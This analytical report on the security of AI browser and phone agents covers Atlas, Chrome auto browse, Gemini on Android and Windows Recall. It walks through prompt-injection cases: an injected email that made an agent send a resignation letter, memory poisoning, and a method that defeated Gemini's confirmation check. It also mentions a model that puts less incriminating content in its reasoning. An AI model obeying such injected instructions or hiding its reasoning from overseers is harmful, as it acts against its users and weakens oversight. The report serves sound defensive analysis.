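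The security company NeuralTrust reported on 24 October that Atlas could mistake text resembling a web address for a request from the user if the user pasted it into the address bar. Babu (2025) retried the attack for *Security Experts Warn of Vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Atlas Browser*, an article published six days later, and Atlas showed a warning instead.

NeuralTrust's demonstration only opened the company's own website. Yet the OECD's *Prompt Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI's Atlas Browser Exposes Users to Security Risks* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, classes the flaw as an incident rather than a hazard because it existed and attackers could exploit it. Counts of AI incidents can therefore include demonstrations that harmed nobody.

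LayerX, a browser security company, reported two problems. One was that a malicious page could plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory, which stores details about the user for later chats. The instructions could then affect those chats on any device. This flaw affected ChatGPT in every browser, but Atlas users were more exposed because Atlas logs them in to ChatGPT by default.

Atlas also offered little protection against ordinary malicious pages. When LayerX opened 103 such pages from real attacks, Atlas stopped only six, or about 6%. In LayerX's earlier tests, Chrome had stopped 47% and Edge 53%. LayerX sells protection against such pages and ran the tests itself, but the difference is too large to dismiss. OpenAI's red teaming had concentrated on the agent, but a browser also needs ordinary protection against pages that try to fool people.

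The clipboard, address-bar and memory attacks and the University of Washington's attack on Atlas were all proofs of concept. They showed that such attacks were possible, but not how often they would succeed.

### How the automated attacker works

OpenAI published its account of the automated attacker on 22 December 2025. The attacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to make the browser agent do something harmful. It tries many approaches, and the training makes it more likely to use the ones that succeed.

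The attacker starts with a goal, such as getting the agent to send an email or make a bank transfer, and writes a prompt injection that might achieve it. It passes the text to a simulator, which runs the agent as if it had found the text while working for a user and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses the record to revise the text, runs the simulation again, and repeats this several times before committing to a final version. The result of the final attack feeds back into the attacker's training, so it gets better at writing later ones.

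OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because harmful tasks can be long, and the attacker may get no feedback on whether an attack has worked until the end. Most earlier automated red teaming looked for simple failures, such as a model outputting a particular phrase or making a single tool call it shouldn't. OpenAI reported that its attacker could steer the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. The company can also use more computing power to search for more attacks, and the attacker should improve as its underlying language models improve.

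OpenAI's attacker has a big advantage over outsiders because it can see the agent's reasoning, which the company doesn't disclose to outside users. Suppose an outsider plants an instruction in an email and the agent ignores it. The agent may never have opened the email, may have recognised the attack, or may have been about to comply until some other rule stopped it. Each possibility calls for a different change to the attack, and without the reasoning, an outsider mostly has to guess which one happened.

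This advantage may shrink with newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. An attacker learns less from reasoning that leaves out relevant information.

In OpenAI's example of the attacker's work, the attacker put a malicious email in a simulated user's inbox, with instructions to resign. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed the instructions and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of writing the reply. In the same post, OpenAI advised users to check confirmation requests carefully and said that sending an email, for example, should trigger one. It didn't explain why that safeguard failed to prevent the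 resignation.

When the attacker finds a new kind of attack, OpenAI trains an updated agent against it, focusing on attacks the current agent fails to resist. OpenAI can also use the records to find weaknesses outside the model, such as in monitoring or the safety instructions that accompany each task. It can use the same process for real-world attacks, imitating what criminals do and then adjusting its defences.

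### The December update and the missing figure

The December update gave every Atlas user a model trained in this way against newly discovered attacks. Paying subscribers had already had access to agent mode for about two months, and the earlier version was presumably vulnerable to at least some of those attacks. OpenAI aimed to make attacks harder and more expensive because it thought prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

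OpenAI's post doesn't give an attack success rate, so the update could have cut the rate from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 0.1%. Readers also can't tell how many attempts the attacker needed, whether the retrained agent resisted other attackers, or whether it became more likely to refuse harmless requests. The resignation letter shows that one attack worked, but it doesn't show how common such attacks were.

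OpenAI's post gave no starting figure for Atlas to compare later tests with. Anthropic had published one for Claude in Chrome, so its later retest could show how much less effective the old safeguards had become.

According to Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas*, researchers told OpenAI in January 2026 that they had made Atlas send phishing messages to a user's contacts and place an unauthorised order. OpenAI acknowledged the risk in February. The researchers still considered Atlas the most hardened browser agent they had tested.

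### Lockdown Mode

Training makes prompt injections less likely to succeed. On 13 February 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits the damage from injections that still succeed. It is mainly meant to stop private data from leaving the conversation.

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that web browsing in Lockdown Mode uses only stored copies of pages, so ChatGPT sends no live request that could carry data to an attacker's server. The mode also limits or turns off images in responses, Deep Research, agent mode, live connections to other services, file downloads, and network access from Canvas, ChatGPT's workspace for writing and code. A hidden instruction could still distort a summary, but it would have far fewer ways to send out the user's data.

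OpenAI first offered the setting to organisations, including businesses, schools and healthcare providers, and extended it to personal accounts in June. It said the setting was for a small group with high security needs, such as executives and security teams, and that most people didn't need it. Administrators can keep selected apps available, which makes the setting more practical but leaves some connections open.

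Lockdown Mode turns off the agent, so it isn't much help to someone who wants ChatGPT to book flights or sort email. OpenAI instead put "Elevated Risk" labels on certain features in ChatGPT, Atlas and its coding assistant Codex, and promised to remove each label once security had improved enough for general use. Fixed limits can also have flaws. Researchers at Check Point found a way round Lockdown Mode that could have exposed users' chats, and OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026).

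### The end of Atlas and newer test results

OpenAI kept making the agent more useful while it worked on security. On 24 February 2026 it made agent mode more persistent at tedious tasks, such as going through hundreds of emails. The change is understandable, since users had complained of "laziness" in other assistants too, but each additional email the agent reads could contain a hidden instruction.

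In *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI gave users about a month's notice that Atlas would stop working on 9 August 2026, less than ten months after launch. OpenAI moved the agent into a ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. The Next Web (2026) reported that the app's built-in browser can log in to accounts and download files, and that the agent uses a separate browser on OpenAI's servers for remote tasks. Atlas's agent couldn't download anything at launch, so the replacement has more ways to cause harm, and earlier findings about Atlas don't establish how safe the replacement is.

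By then OpenAI was also using an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to train its main models. It trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs (the stage that shapes how an existing model behaves). The Hacker News (2026) reported that GPT-Red learned by self-play, training at the same time as a varied group of defending models. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find better attacks, which the defenders then have to learn to resist. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5, a model four months older, on OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection, and credited this work for the improvement.

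In a direct attack, the user tries to override the developer's instructions. Indirect attacks are hidden in emails and web pages, and they are the main worry for someone using a browser agent. NeuralTrust noted that GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 in OpenAI's June 2026 test of attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services, but 0.910 when it was calling software functions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* concluded from later results that agents' security still depended on the permissions and controls around the model.

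GPT-6 Astra did considerably better. OpenAI reports its own results as the share of attacks a model resisted, and the table shows them as attack success rates. The last row is from a browsing task where the model could reach a simulated message board full of improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated indirect attacks, per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% |
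| Gray Swan's indirect attacks, within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Followed instructions on the message board | 52% | 0% |

The rate fell by a factor of 18 in OpenAI's own test but only by about three in Gray Swan's. Part of the difference comes from counting single attempts in one test and 15 in the other, but that can't explain all of it. For an attacker to succeed within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time, the average chance per attempt must be at least

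1 − (1 − 0.085)^(1/15) ≈ 0.6%.

That is nearly three times the 0.21% in OpenAI's test. If the successes were concentrated in a few scenarios, as they were in Anthropic's browser test, the average would have to be higher still. OpenAI used GPT-Red in both training and the in-house test, so it isn't surprising that Astra did especially well in the latter. The Gray Swan result is probably better evidence of how Astra would cope with other people's attacks.

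The message board test shows the risk of reading any one score too generously. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted more than 96% of OpenAI's automated indirect attacks, yet followed the board's instructions in about half of its runs. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the message board test to provoke failures, so 52% isn't an estimate of what happens in ordinary use, although criminals also revise their attacks.

Results are even harder to compare between companies. Anthropic reported a 20.0% attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts, using one selection of Gray Swan's attacks, while OpenAI reported 27.0% for the same model and number of attempts, using another selection. Astra's 8.5% therefore isn't directly comparable to the 2.0% that Anthropic reported for Opus 5. None of these figures is specific to browser agents.

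OpenAI also tested the models on workplace and browsing tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Instructions about when to ask for approval reduced the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. The tasks were deliberately difficult, but the results support keeping approval rules even when a model has become much more careful.

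### Whether OpenAI should have released Atlas so widely

The argument for an early release is that defences improve fastest in real use, and Atlas offers some support for it. Outsiders exposed the clipboard and address-bar problems within days, and both were better protected by the end of October. OpenAI could also monitor for attacks across all its users and feed what it learned into training. If prompt injection can never be fully solved, OpenAI could never have released Atlas by waiting for a complete solution.

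The main improvement OpenAI documented in 2025 didn't depend on public use. OpenAI's automated attacker found the new attacks in a simulator, so the company could have delayed the launch another two months to run the same search. That wouldn't have found every attack, but it could have spared early users some of the risk.

Those users had warnings but may not have understood them well. George Chalhoub of University College London told Nolan that people could easily import all their passwords and browsing history without realising what they were sharing. Willison pointed out that rapid response does little for the first people an attack reaches. On launch day he had said he wouldn't trust any browser agent until security researchers had tested it thoroughly.

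Researchers could have found the clipboard and address-bar flaws with just a copy of the browser and permission to attack it. A smaller preview with a good bug bounty would probably have exposed them just as quickly, with fewer people's accounts at risk. It would have been less likely to attract criminals, so OpenAI would have learned less about their methods, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff while the company was still finding new classes of attack on its own.

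## Gemini in Chrome and Android: limits built into the product

OpenAI's main defence for Atlas was to train the agent to resist attacks. Google also trains its models this way, but on 8 December 2025 it published a design for Chrome that assumes the training will sometimes fail. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes the model that plans the agent's actions as "inherently vulnerable" to prompt injection, because it has to read web pages written by strangers. Much of the design limits what that model can do after an attack succeeds.

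Google calls the agent auto browse. It is part of Gemini in Chrome, an assistant that answers questions about open pages. Google introduced the assistant in September 2025, according to ForkLog. Auto browse can also click, type and move between sites in the user's browser, using their logins. Google opened it to paying subscribers seven weeks after publishing the design.

### One shopping task, step by step

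Parker gives the example of a user shopping for a T-shirt. One of the shop's customer reviews could contain a hidden instruction to open the user's webmail and copy the latest messages.

The user types the request, checks Gemini's proposed plan and clicks to start. A Gemini model called the planner then reads the shop's page and proposes the next action. Google has trained the planner on known attacks and instructs it to give the user's request priority over anything on the page, a technique called spotlighting. Both measures make the planner less likely to obey the review, but it still could.

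Before the browser carries out an action, a second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether the action serves the user's goal. It receives only metadata about the action, not the page's raw content. If the user asked to buy a T-shirt, the critic would approve adding one to the basket but veto opening webmail. When it vetoes an action, it sends feedback to the planner, which tries a different plan. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

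The critic never reads the review, so the review can't manipulate it directly. But the critic judges proposals from the planner, which has read the review. If the metadata includes text the planner wrote, a manipulated planner could pass along some of the attacker's words. Parker doesn't specify what the metadata contains.

Isolation also gives the critic less information. If the fake review only leads the planner to pick an overpriced T-shirt, the action is still "add a T-shirt to the basket", and the critic is unlikely to block it. Anthropic's action classifier for Claude in Chrome has a similar weakness, but it may look at a picture of the page, which gives it more context but also means hidden text could mislead it. Google gave its critic less context to reduce that risk.

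If the critic makes a mistake, Agent Origin Sets should limit the damage. They apply the idea behind the same-origin policy to the agent by sorting websites into two sets for each session. The agent may only read sites in the read-only set, but may read, click and type on sites in the read-writable set. For the T-shirt task, the shop would be read-writable, a page comparing sizes might be read-only, and the webmail would be in neither set. Chrome can then withhold the webmail's content from the planner, so the planner can't leak the messages. The same rule hides parts of a page that come from unrelated sites, such as banner ads.

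A separate gating function decides whether a new site is relevant to the task, and like the critic, it doesn't read untrusted pages. This is close to what Trail of Bits recommended but more flexible, because an agent can still carry a flight time from an email to a calendar if the gating function accepts both sites. The sets still apply to whole sites, so if the agent may write on the shop's site and the shop publishes customer reviews, an attacker could in principle try to make the agent post private information there as a review.

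A web address can carry private data to whoever runs the site, so Chrome restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones. It also checks a list of sensitive sites, and the agent must ask the user before opening one that handles banking or personal medical information. When a page moves to a new site by itself, a version of the critic checks that site too.

The agent should stop at checkout and ask the user to complete the purchase. It should also ask before sending a message or letting Google's password manager sign in to a site. The agent's planner never receives the stored passwords. A classifier scans each page for prompt injections during the task and blocks actions based on content it flags as malicious. The user can follow each step in a work log and take over at any point.

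### Which limits are firm

At about the same time, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised designers to focus on fixed safeguards that limit what a system can do (The Hacker News, 2025). Chrome's design only partly follows this advice.

| Part of the design | What enforces it | Kind of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Check on addresses written by the model | Fixed rule | Firm |
| Question before opening a listed bank or medical site | Fixed list | Firm for sites on the list |
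| Keeping stored passwords from the planner | Separate password manager | Firm |
| Agent Origin Sets | The browser, but a model judges which sites belong | Firm once the sets are right |
| Stop before payments and messages | Fixed rules and models | Partly firm |
| User Alignment Critic | Model that can't read pages | Lowers the odds |
| Page classifier | Model | Lowers the odds |
| Spotlighting and training | The planner itself | Lowers the odds |

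The agent may not always stop before a payment. Parker writes that it "will try to pause", since the system first has to recognise that a click is a purchase. Google's help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* lists completing a purchase without the user's permission among the agent's possible mistakes.

The origin sets are the most ambitious part of the design, and in December 2025 Google had only partly built them. Parker acknowledged that the first version tracked only the read-writable set, because Google found it hard to find the right balance before seeing how the limits affected real tasks. Presumably the agent could act only on approved sites, but Chrome didn't yet keep a separate list of what the agent could read. So an advert embedded in the shop's page might have reached the planner, although the full design would have hidden it.

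It isn't clear whether Google has fully implemented this design. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), published in August, describes the design again for business customers. It states that Chrome limits the agent to sites strictly relevant to its task, but doesn't mention the read-only set. The code of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, has switches for checking with a server before the agent visits a new site. In one setting, the browser records the server's decision but doesn't enforce it. This is a sensible way to measure how often a new rule would interrupt people, but it doesn't protect them. The code doesn't show which settings Google uses in the released browser.

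### Automated attacks and the bug bounty

Google tests the whole system with automated red teaming. Security researchers write a varied set of attacks, language models expand it, and the red-teaming software builds malicious websites in a sandbox, where they can't affect real accounts. Google gives priority to attacks that could reach many people, such as those in social media posts and adverts, and to attacks that could do lasting harm, such as by making payments or stealing login details.

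OpenAI trained its attacker for Atlas by rewarding it for successful attacks. Parker describes a system that generates variations on human ideas, but doesn't say whether the system learns from its failures. Variations help test whether a defence recognises an attack in general or only one phrasing of it, but they are less likely to produce an approach that none of the researchers had thought of.

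Google uses the attack success rate mainly to check its own engineering changes. If the rate rises after a change to the planner, the engineers know they may have made the agent less secure and can fix it before release. Detecting a rise reliably takes many attacks. If a change doubles the true rate from 1% to 2%, a test with 1,000 attacks should show about 10 successes before the change and 20 after, but chance alone produces a gap that large about 8% of the time when nothing has changed. With 10,000 attacks, the expected counts are 100 and 200, a gap too large to plausibly be chance. Automation makes tests of that size practical, though 10,000 variations on a few dozen ideas provide much less information than 10,000 unrelated attacks.

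Google pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach of the agent's security boundaries. The Hacker News listed three kinds of prompt injection that qualify: making the agent act without confirmation, taking sensitive data without giving the user a real chance to refuse, and bypassing a safeguard that should have stopped the attack. The overpriced T-shirt example would probably not qualify, because the user still has to approve the purchase. This limit is reasonable, but it gives researchers little incentive to study attacks that mislead the agent and leave the user to approve the result.

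Google doesn't appear to have published an attack success rate for Chrome's agent. Parker's account of the design explains how Google uses the rate but gives no figure, and neither do the launch announcement, the help page or Berschadski's article. Google reported only relative improvements for Gemini 3, the model behind auto browse at its launch, according to VentureBeat's comparison of three developers' disclosures.

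Google knows how to do this measurement. Google DeepMind (2025) tested several defences for Gemini and found that simple ones did well against basic attacks, then designed further tests around adaptive attackers. But those tests covered the model's use of software tools, months before Google released a browser agent. The public contest described earlier also used an older Gemini model, without Chrome's protections. Readers who want a figure for the product itself have to rely on independent tests.

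This matters more for Google than it would for a company that relied on training alone, because Google's central claim about its design is that the layers work together. Testing Gemini with and without the critic and the origin sets would show how much they contribute. Anthropic published such figures for Claude in Chrome, but nobody outside Google can make the comparison for Gemini.

### The rollout in 2026

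Google released auto browse in preview on 28 January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google lets the browser take control with major updates to Gemini* (2026). It was available on computers to US subscribers with AI Pro or AI Ultra, Google's more expensive AI plans. At the launch, Tabriz reported in *The new era of browsing* that testers had already used it to collect tax documents, check whether they had paid their bills and renew driving licences. Several of these tasks involve the kind of account that Google, on its help page, tells users to watch most closely.

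The assistant that only answers questions spread faster than the agent, auto browse. *Gemini in Chrome expands further to Latin America and the Middle East* (Dent, 2026) reported its arrival in those regions and in Africa on 10 June. *Gemini in Chrome is expanding to even more desktop users* (Gangwar, 2026) reported its arrival for desktop users in the UK on 14 July. Gemini in Chrome may therefore be available in a country where auto browse is not.

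On 12 May Google announced Gemini in Chrome and auto browse for Android phones in the United States. 9to5Google (2026) reported that the rollout would begin at the end of June on selected devices with at least 4 GB of memory and Android 12 or later. Dsilva (2026) wrote in *Tap into the power of Gemini in Chrome on Android* that by 18 August every Android user in the country could use the assistant, and AI Pro and Ultra subscribers could use auto browse.

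The rollout reached India next, in October. Cubbins (2026), in *Google expands Gemini in Chrome to Android in India*, reported that auto browse was available there on desktop and the assistant on Android, while Kanchwala, in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*, reported that auto browse was available on both platforms. On 3 December Google extended auto browse to the cheaper AI Plus plan in the United States and India. McNeal (2026), in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*, noted that Google sells that plan in more than 160 countries and territories.

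Google took ten months to extend its agent from its more expensive plans to a cheaper one, while OpenAI launched Atlas's agent to subscribers worldwide in a day. Google has said little about why it chose this pace. Security may be one reason. Cost may be another, since agents are expensive to run, and Google's help page lists daily limits of 20 tasks for Pro subscribers and 200 for Ultra subscribers.

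The same page calls the agent "experimental" and says users are responsible for what it does, including unexpected purchases. It describes monitoring as the most important protection and warns that the safeguards aren't meant to replace it. That advice conflicts with the reason people hand over chores, which is to avoid watching them. It is also hard to reconcile with the daily limits. An Ultra subscriber who used all 200 tasks and watched each for five minutes would spend almost 17 hours a day watching.

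### Calendar invitations

On Android phones, Gemini also works outside the browser, where it can read notifications, manage a calendar, open apps and control home devices. Researchers had shown how to attack it well before Google released auto browse.

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, hid instructions for Gemini in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. The attack began when the user asked Gemini an ordinary question, such as what meetings were coming up, and the assistant read the planted text. An attacker didn't need special equipment or access to the victim's phone. The researchers demonstrated 14 attack scenarios on Gemini's web app, its mobile app and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant, using only their own accounts.

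In some scenarios Gemini gave the user spam or false information. In others the attack deleted calendar events, took information from emails and meetings, or revealed roughly where the user was. The attack could also start a Zoom call that streamed video of the user, turn on a boiler and open the windows of a flat. An open window can let in a burglar, a kind of physical risk that mistakes by a browser agent mostly don't create.

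The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risk. This isn't an attack success rate. They adapted a method from car security, which combines the worst harm a threat could do with a likelihood score, the average of six ratings from 0 to 3. Take an attack that needs only a laptop (3), no expertise (3), less than a day's preparation (3) and the victim's email address (2), works at any time (3) and starts when the user asks a common question (2). Its likelihood score is

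(3 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 ≈ 2.7,

which counts as "very likely". If it opens a window, which the researchers class as severe harm, the overall risk is "very high". The method is useful for deciding what to fix first, but the scores are judgements about how easy an attack would be, and don't predict how many people will suffer one.

Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days to develop fixes, and on 26 June it gave them a statement saying it had added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and classifiers to detect prompt injections. Google said it had deployed these to all users before the researchers published. The researchers estimated that suitable fixes would reduce the risks to between very low and medium.

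### Message notifications

Yair, of the security company SafeBreach, then tried to get past the new defences. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair*, published on 3 June 2026, describes prompt injections that arrive in message notifications. On Android, Gemini can read notifications aloud and reply to them, so an attacker only has to send a message through WhatsApp, Slack, SMS or a similar app and wait for the victim to ask Gemini about new notifications.

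The simplest attack made Gemini announce a message that nobody had sent and attribute it to a real contact. The attacker didn't need to know the contact's name, so the same attack could go to many people. SafeBreach points out that people often have notifications read to them when they can't look at the screen, such as while driving. A driver who hears that the boss wants a file uploaded has little reason to doubt it.

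Making Gemini act was harder because Google's first round of fixes had blocked the old technique. When Yair hid an instruction to open a window after the user's next reply, Gemini refused every time. Google seemed to have added a check that compared the user's "yes" with the question Gemini had just asked. Yair got around this by making the check register one question while the user heard and answered another, so the user approved an action without knowing it.

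With that method he again opened windows and started a Zoom video stream. He also planted false information in Gemini's long-term memory and scheduled a daily task that read out the user's recent messages, neither of which the earlier research had managed. Gemini's memory is tied to the user's account, so an attack on a phone could affect the same person's tablet, computer or smart speaker.

SafeBreach reported the findings on 17 August 2025, less than two months after Google's statement about the calendar attacks. On 14 November Google confirmed that an improved classifier had stopped the reported attacks. SafeBreach then waited more than six months to publish the details. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had used the technique against real victims.

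Google responded properly in both cases, taking about three or four months, but the kind of fix is a problem. Google had already listed classifiers among its defences in June, and Yair got past those defences by August. A better classifier makes the next attack harder to write, but it can still misclassify hostile text.

### Whether Chrome's limits cover the phone assistant

Auto browse is the same kind of agent on an Android phone as on a computer, and Google's *Bringing the best of Gemini in Chrome to Android* promises "the same security protections we offer on desktop". Google wrote in May that the agent would ask for confirmation before sensitive tasks. Dsilva's August announcement promises this only for "some sensitive tasks", which is probably more accurate.

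Google hasn't made the same promise for the assistant that reads notifications. Its fixes for that assistant are classifiers and confirmations, which resemble the less strict parts of Chrome's design, plus rules for web addresses. Training can carry over to any product that uses the same model, perhaps even to Siri, for which Apple is using Gemini models. Origin sets are harder to carry over because they sort websites by address, and a text message or a boiler doesn't have a web address.

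When a user asks Gemini for their messages, the phone could block every action except reading until the user makes a new request. Parker describes something similar in Chrome, where Google separates tools that only read data from tools that change something, and checks that each use suits the task.

Google had already tried to stop injected text from triggering other tools on the phone, but its check relied on a conversation that the attacker could partly write. The User Alignment Critic avoids some of that problem because it is kept away from untrusted content. It might still not have stopped Yair's attack, because any such check needs a record of what the user agreed to, and a voice assistant's only record is the conversation. A confirmation button drawn by the phone, naming the action in plain words, would be much harder to fake. It would also be a nuisance to a driver, which is presumably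 why voice assistants accept a spoken "yes".

The two products are also becoming less distinct. Gemini Spark, another of Google's agents, can now use auto browse in Chrome. Google's *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome* explains that Spark can, with permission, use a person's logged-in accounts and saved passwords, and that it hands payments back to the user. According to the help page, Spark also draws on connected apps, earlier chats and the user's location. A hostile message in a connected app could therefore reach an agent that has the user's logins. The origin sets alone wouldn't keep the message out, because they limit websites, so Chrome's checks on tools would have to catch it.

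Spark sometimes works instead in a remote browser hosted by Google, which doesn't share the user's logins. If a site there asks for a password, the task can't continue until the user signs in personally. This takes away some of the convenience that Google added the Chrome connection to provide.

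## Windows Recall and Copilot: a launch withdrawn for security reasons

In June 2024 Microsoft withdrew a Windows feature called Recall five days before its launch, after researchers showed how easily a thief could copy the data it collected. Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds so that people can search for anything they have seen on their computer. Unlike a browser agent, it doesn't click or type for the user, but it does keep a copy of what they see in their email, bank and medical accounts. A thief who stole that copy could read the information without logging in to the accounts.

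### The pledge and the announcement

On 3 May 2024, after a US government review of a 2023 cyberattack on Microsoft, the company's chief executive sent all employees a memo titled *Prioritizing security above all else*. Nadella (2024) told them to "do security" whenever it conflicted with another priority, including new features. He also said that part of senior leaders' pay would depend on progress with security.

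Microsoft announced Recall 17 days later. It was the main attraction of Copilot+ PCs, a new class of Windows computer with a chip for running AI models on the device, and both were due on 18 June. A user could type "red barn" and find the screens where one had appeared. Microsoft stressed that the screenshots never left the computer, but Meyer (2024), in *Privacy regulators quiz Microsoft over Windows' incoming Recall AI feature*, reported questions from regulators two days after the announcement.

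Microsoft normally tests new Windows features with Windows Insiders, volunteers who run unfinished versions of the system, but it skipped that step with Recall. Notepad, The Verge's newsletter about Microsoft, reported that the company had developed Recall "largely in secret", outside the usual Insider testing. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2024) also noted the lack of a public preview. It thought Recall had apparently not gone through a security-by-design review either, though this is an outsider's inference. Microsoft did mention "early internal testing", but its examples were of employees finding old slides and excluding apps they didn't want recorded, not of anyone attacking the feature.

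All this is hard to reconcile with the pledge. Recall must have been nearly finished when Nadella wrote his memo, and the 17 days before the announcement were too few to redesign it. But Microsoft could have postponed the announcement, which is more or less what Nadella had told employees to do in such a case.

### What researchers found before the launch

Microsoft had left Recall's code in a preview version of Windows, and a Windows enthusiast published a tool that switched it on, so researchers could test Recall on older computers weeks before the new ones went on sale.

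One of the first was Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who used to work for Microsoft. In *Stealing everything you've ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC*, he reported that Recall extracted the text from each screenshot and saved it, unencrypted, in an ordinary database file in the user's folder. Microsoft had said the data was encrypted, and in a sense it was, because Windows usually encrypts the whole disk. This protects the data if someone steals the laptop while it is switched off, but once the owner logs in, Windows decrypts files for any program that opens them, including malware.

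Criminals already use programs called infostealers to collect passwords from infected computers. Beaumont ran an ordinary infostealer on his own machine, and Microsoft's security software detected it. But the automatic clean-up took more than ten minutes to start, and by then the infostealer had taken his Recall data.

The text database made such a theft quick. Beaumont found that several days of use took up about 90 KB. If "several" means five, three months of text comes to about 1.6 MB, which a connection uploading 10 megabits a second could send in

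1.6 × 8 / 10 ≈ 1.3 seconds.

The screenshots themselves would take much longer to send. Microsoft allowed about two dozen gigabytes for three months of them on a typical computer, and sending 24 GB over the same connection would take more than five hours. But a thief looking for bank details or a confidential contract mostly needs the text.

Recall's database also kept emails that users had deleted and messages set to disappear. Privacy specialists told Beaumont they were extremely worried about victims of domestic abuse, whose partners may use the same computer. Cunningham repeated the test for the technology news site Ars Technica in *Windows Recall demands an extraordinary level of trust that Microsoft hasn't earned* and confirmed that the data was easy to find. He could open another person's entire Recall history from a second administrator account on the same computer by dismissing one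 warning.

Beaumont held back technical details to give Microsoft time, and urged it to withdraw the feature and release a better version later. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, published a tool called TotalRecall, which copied and searched the database. He wanted to push Microsoft to make changes before the launch, then two weeks away, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Hacker Tool Extracts All the Data Collected By Windows' New Recall AI*.

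### Two changes of plan in a week

Microsoft at first kept the launch date. On 7 June, it announced in *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) that Recall would launch 11 days later with several changes. Recall would be off unless the user turned it on. Users would have to sign in with Windows Hello, which normally checks a face or fingerprint, before they could search, and Windows would decrypt the screenshots only after that check.

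On 13 June Microsoft dropped the planned release date and said Recall would go to Windows Insiders first, "in the coming weeks". Its president, Brad Smith, testified before Congress the same day and repeated that the screenshots were encrypted and stayed on the device. The Record's *Microsoft shelves Recall feature release after security uproar* (2024) also quotes Senator Ron Wyden, who accused the company of building spyware into Windows less than a month after promising to put security first.

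The computers went on sale on time, but Microsoft changed their setup process to leave Recall out. Notepad reported that the company's marketing still featured Recall prominently. Microsoft also removed Recall from test versions of Windows, according to TechRadar's *Windows 11's controversial Recall feature hasn't just been ditched from Copilot+ PCs*.

Recall was fairly easy to withdraw because the computers worked well without it and no customers relied on it yet. Delaying the computers themselves would have been far harder, since Beaumont had counted ten models already on order from the major manufacturers.

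The public demonstrations also came before the launch, partly by luck. If Microsoft had kept Recall's code out of the preview version of Windows, outsiders would have started testing on 18 June, on computers customers had already bought. Microsoft could still have switched Recall off with an update, but by then some people would have had days or weeks of unprotected screenshots on their disks. OpenAI could have left agent mode out of Atlas just as easily, but researchers published their attacks on Atlas only after its release.

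It also helped that nobody could dispute the flaw. Recall's database opened every time, for anyone who tried, so a journalist could check the claim in an afternoon. A prompt injection may work once in a hundred attempts, and a company can reply that it has since trained the model to resist it. Microsoft would have had to defend Recall's design, in the same month that its president answered questions in Congress about security failures.

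### How the two designs differ

Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (27 September 2024) describes the new version. The table compares it with the version researchers tested in May and June.

| Part | First design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Default setting | On, unless the user turned it off | Off, unless the user turns it on; users can also remove it |
| Encryption | Disk encryption only, so data was readable after login | A separate key for each screenshot, and an encrypted search index |
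| Sign-in | The normal Windows login | Windows Hello face or fingerprint check, with a PIN as a fallback |
| Isolation | Ordinary files in the user's folder | Screenshots processed in a protected area of memory |
| Sensitive data | No filter for passwords or account numbers | Filter for passwords, card numbers and national ID numbers, on by default |

The protected area of memory is called an enclave. The computer's hypervisor, a layer of software beneath Windows, keeps it separate from everything else, so even an administrator can't look inside. Recall's encryption keys work only in the enclave. When the user searches, the enclave checks that they have signed in, finds the matching screenshots, decrypts them and passes them to the program that displays them. Permission to search expires after a while, and Recall limits how fast anyone can query it, which should slow down malware trying to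 copy the whole archive.

Microsoft had promised the first three changes in its June announcement, but not the enclave or the filter for sensitive data. If it had kept to the launch date, customers would probably have received a version without either.

Microsoft also described its testing this time. An internal team spent months reviewing the design and trying to break in, and an outside security company did its own review. But Microsoft didn't name the outside company, say how many flaws the two teams found or publish either report.

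Microsoft had expected to release the Insider preview within weeks, but it took more than five months. The preview began on 22 November 2024 on computers with Qualcomm processors, and Microsoft's *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024) records that owners of AMD and Intel models could join on 6 December. In April 2025, ten months after the original date, Copilot+ PC owners in general began to receive Recall, as GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch, Microsoft's Windows Recall still raises security* (2026) reported.

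### Problems with the filter

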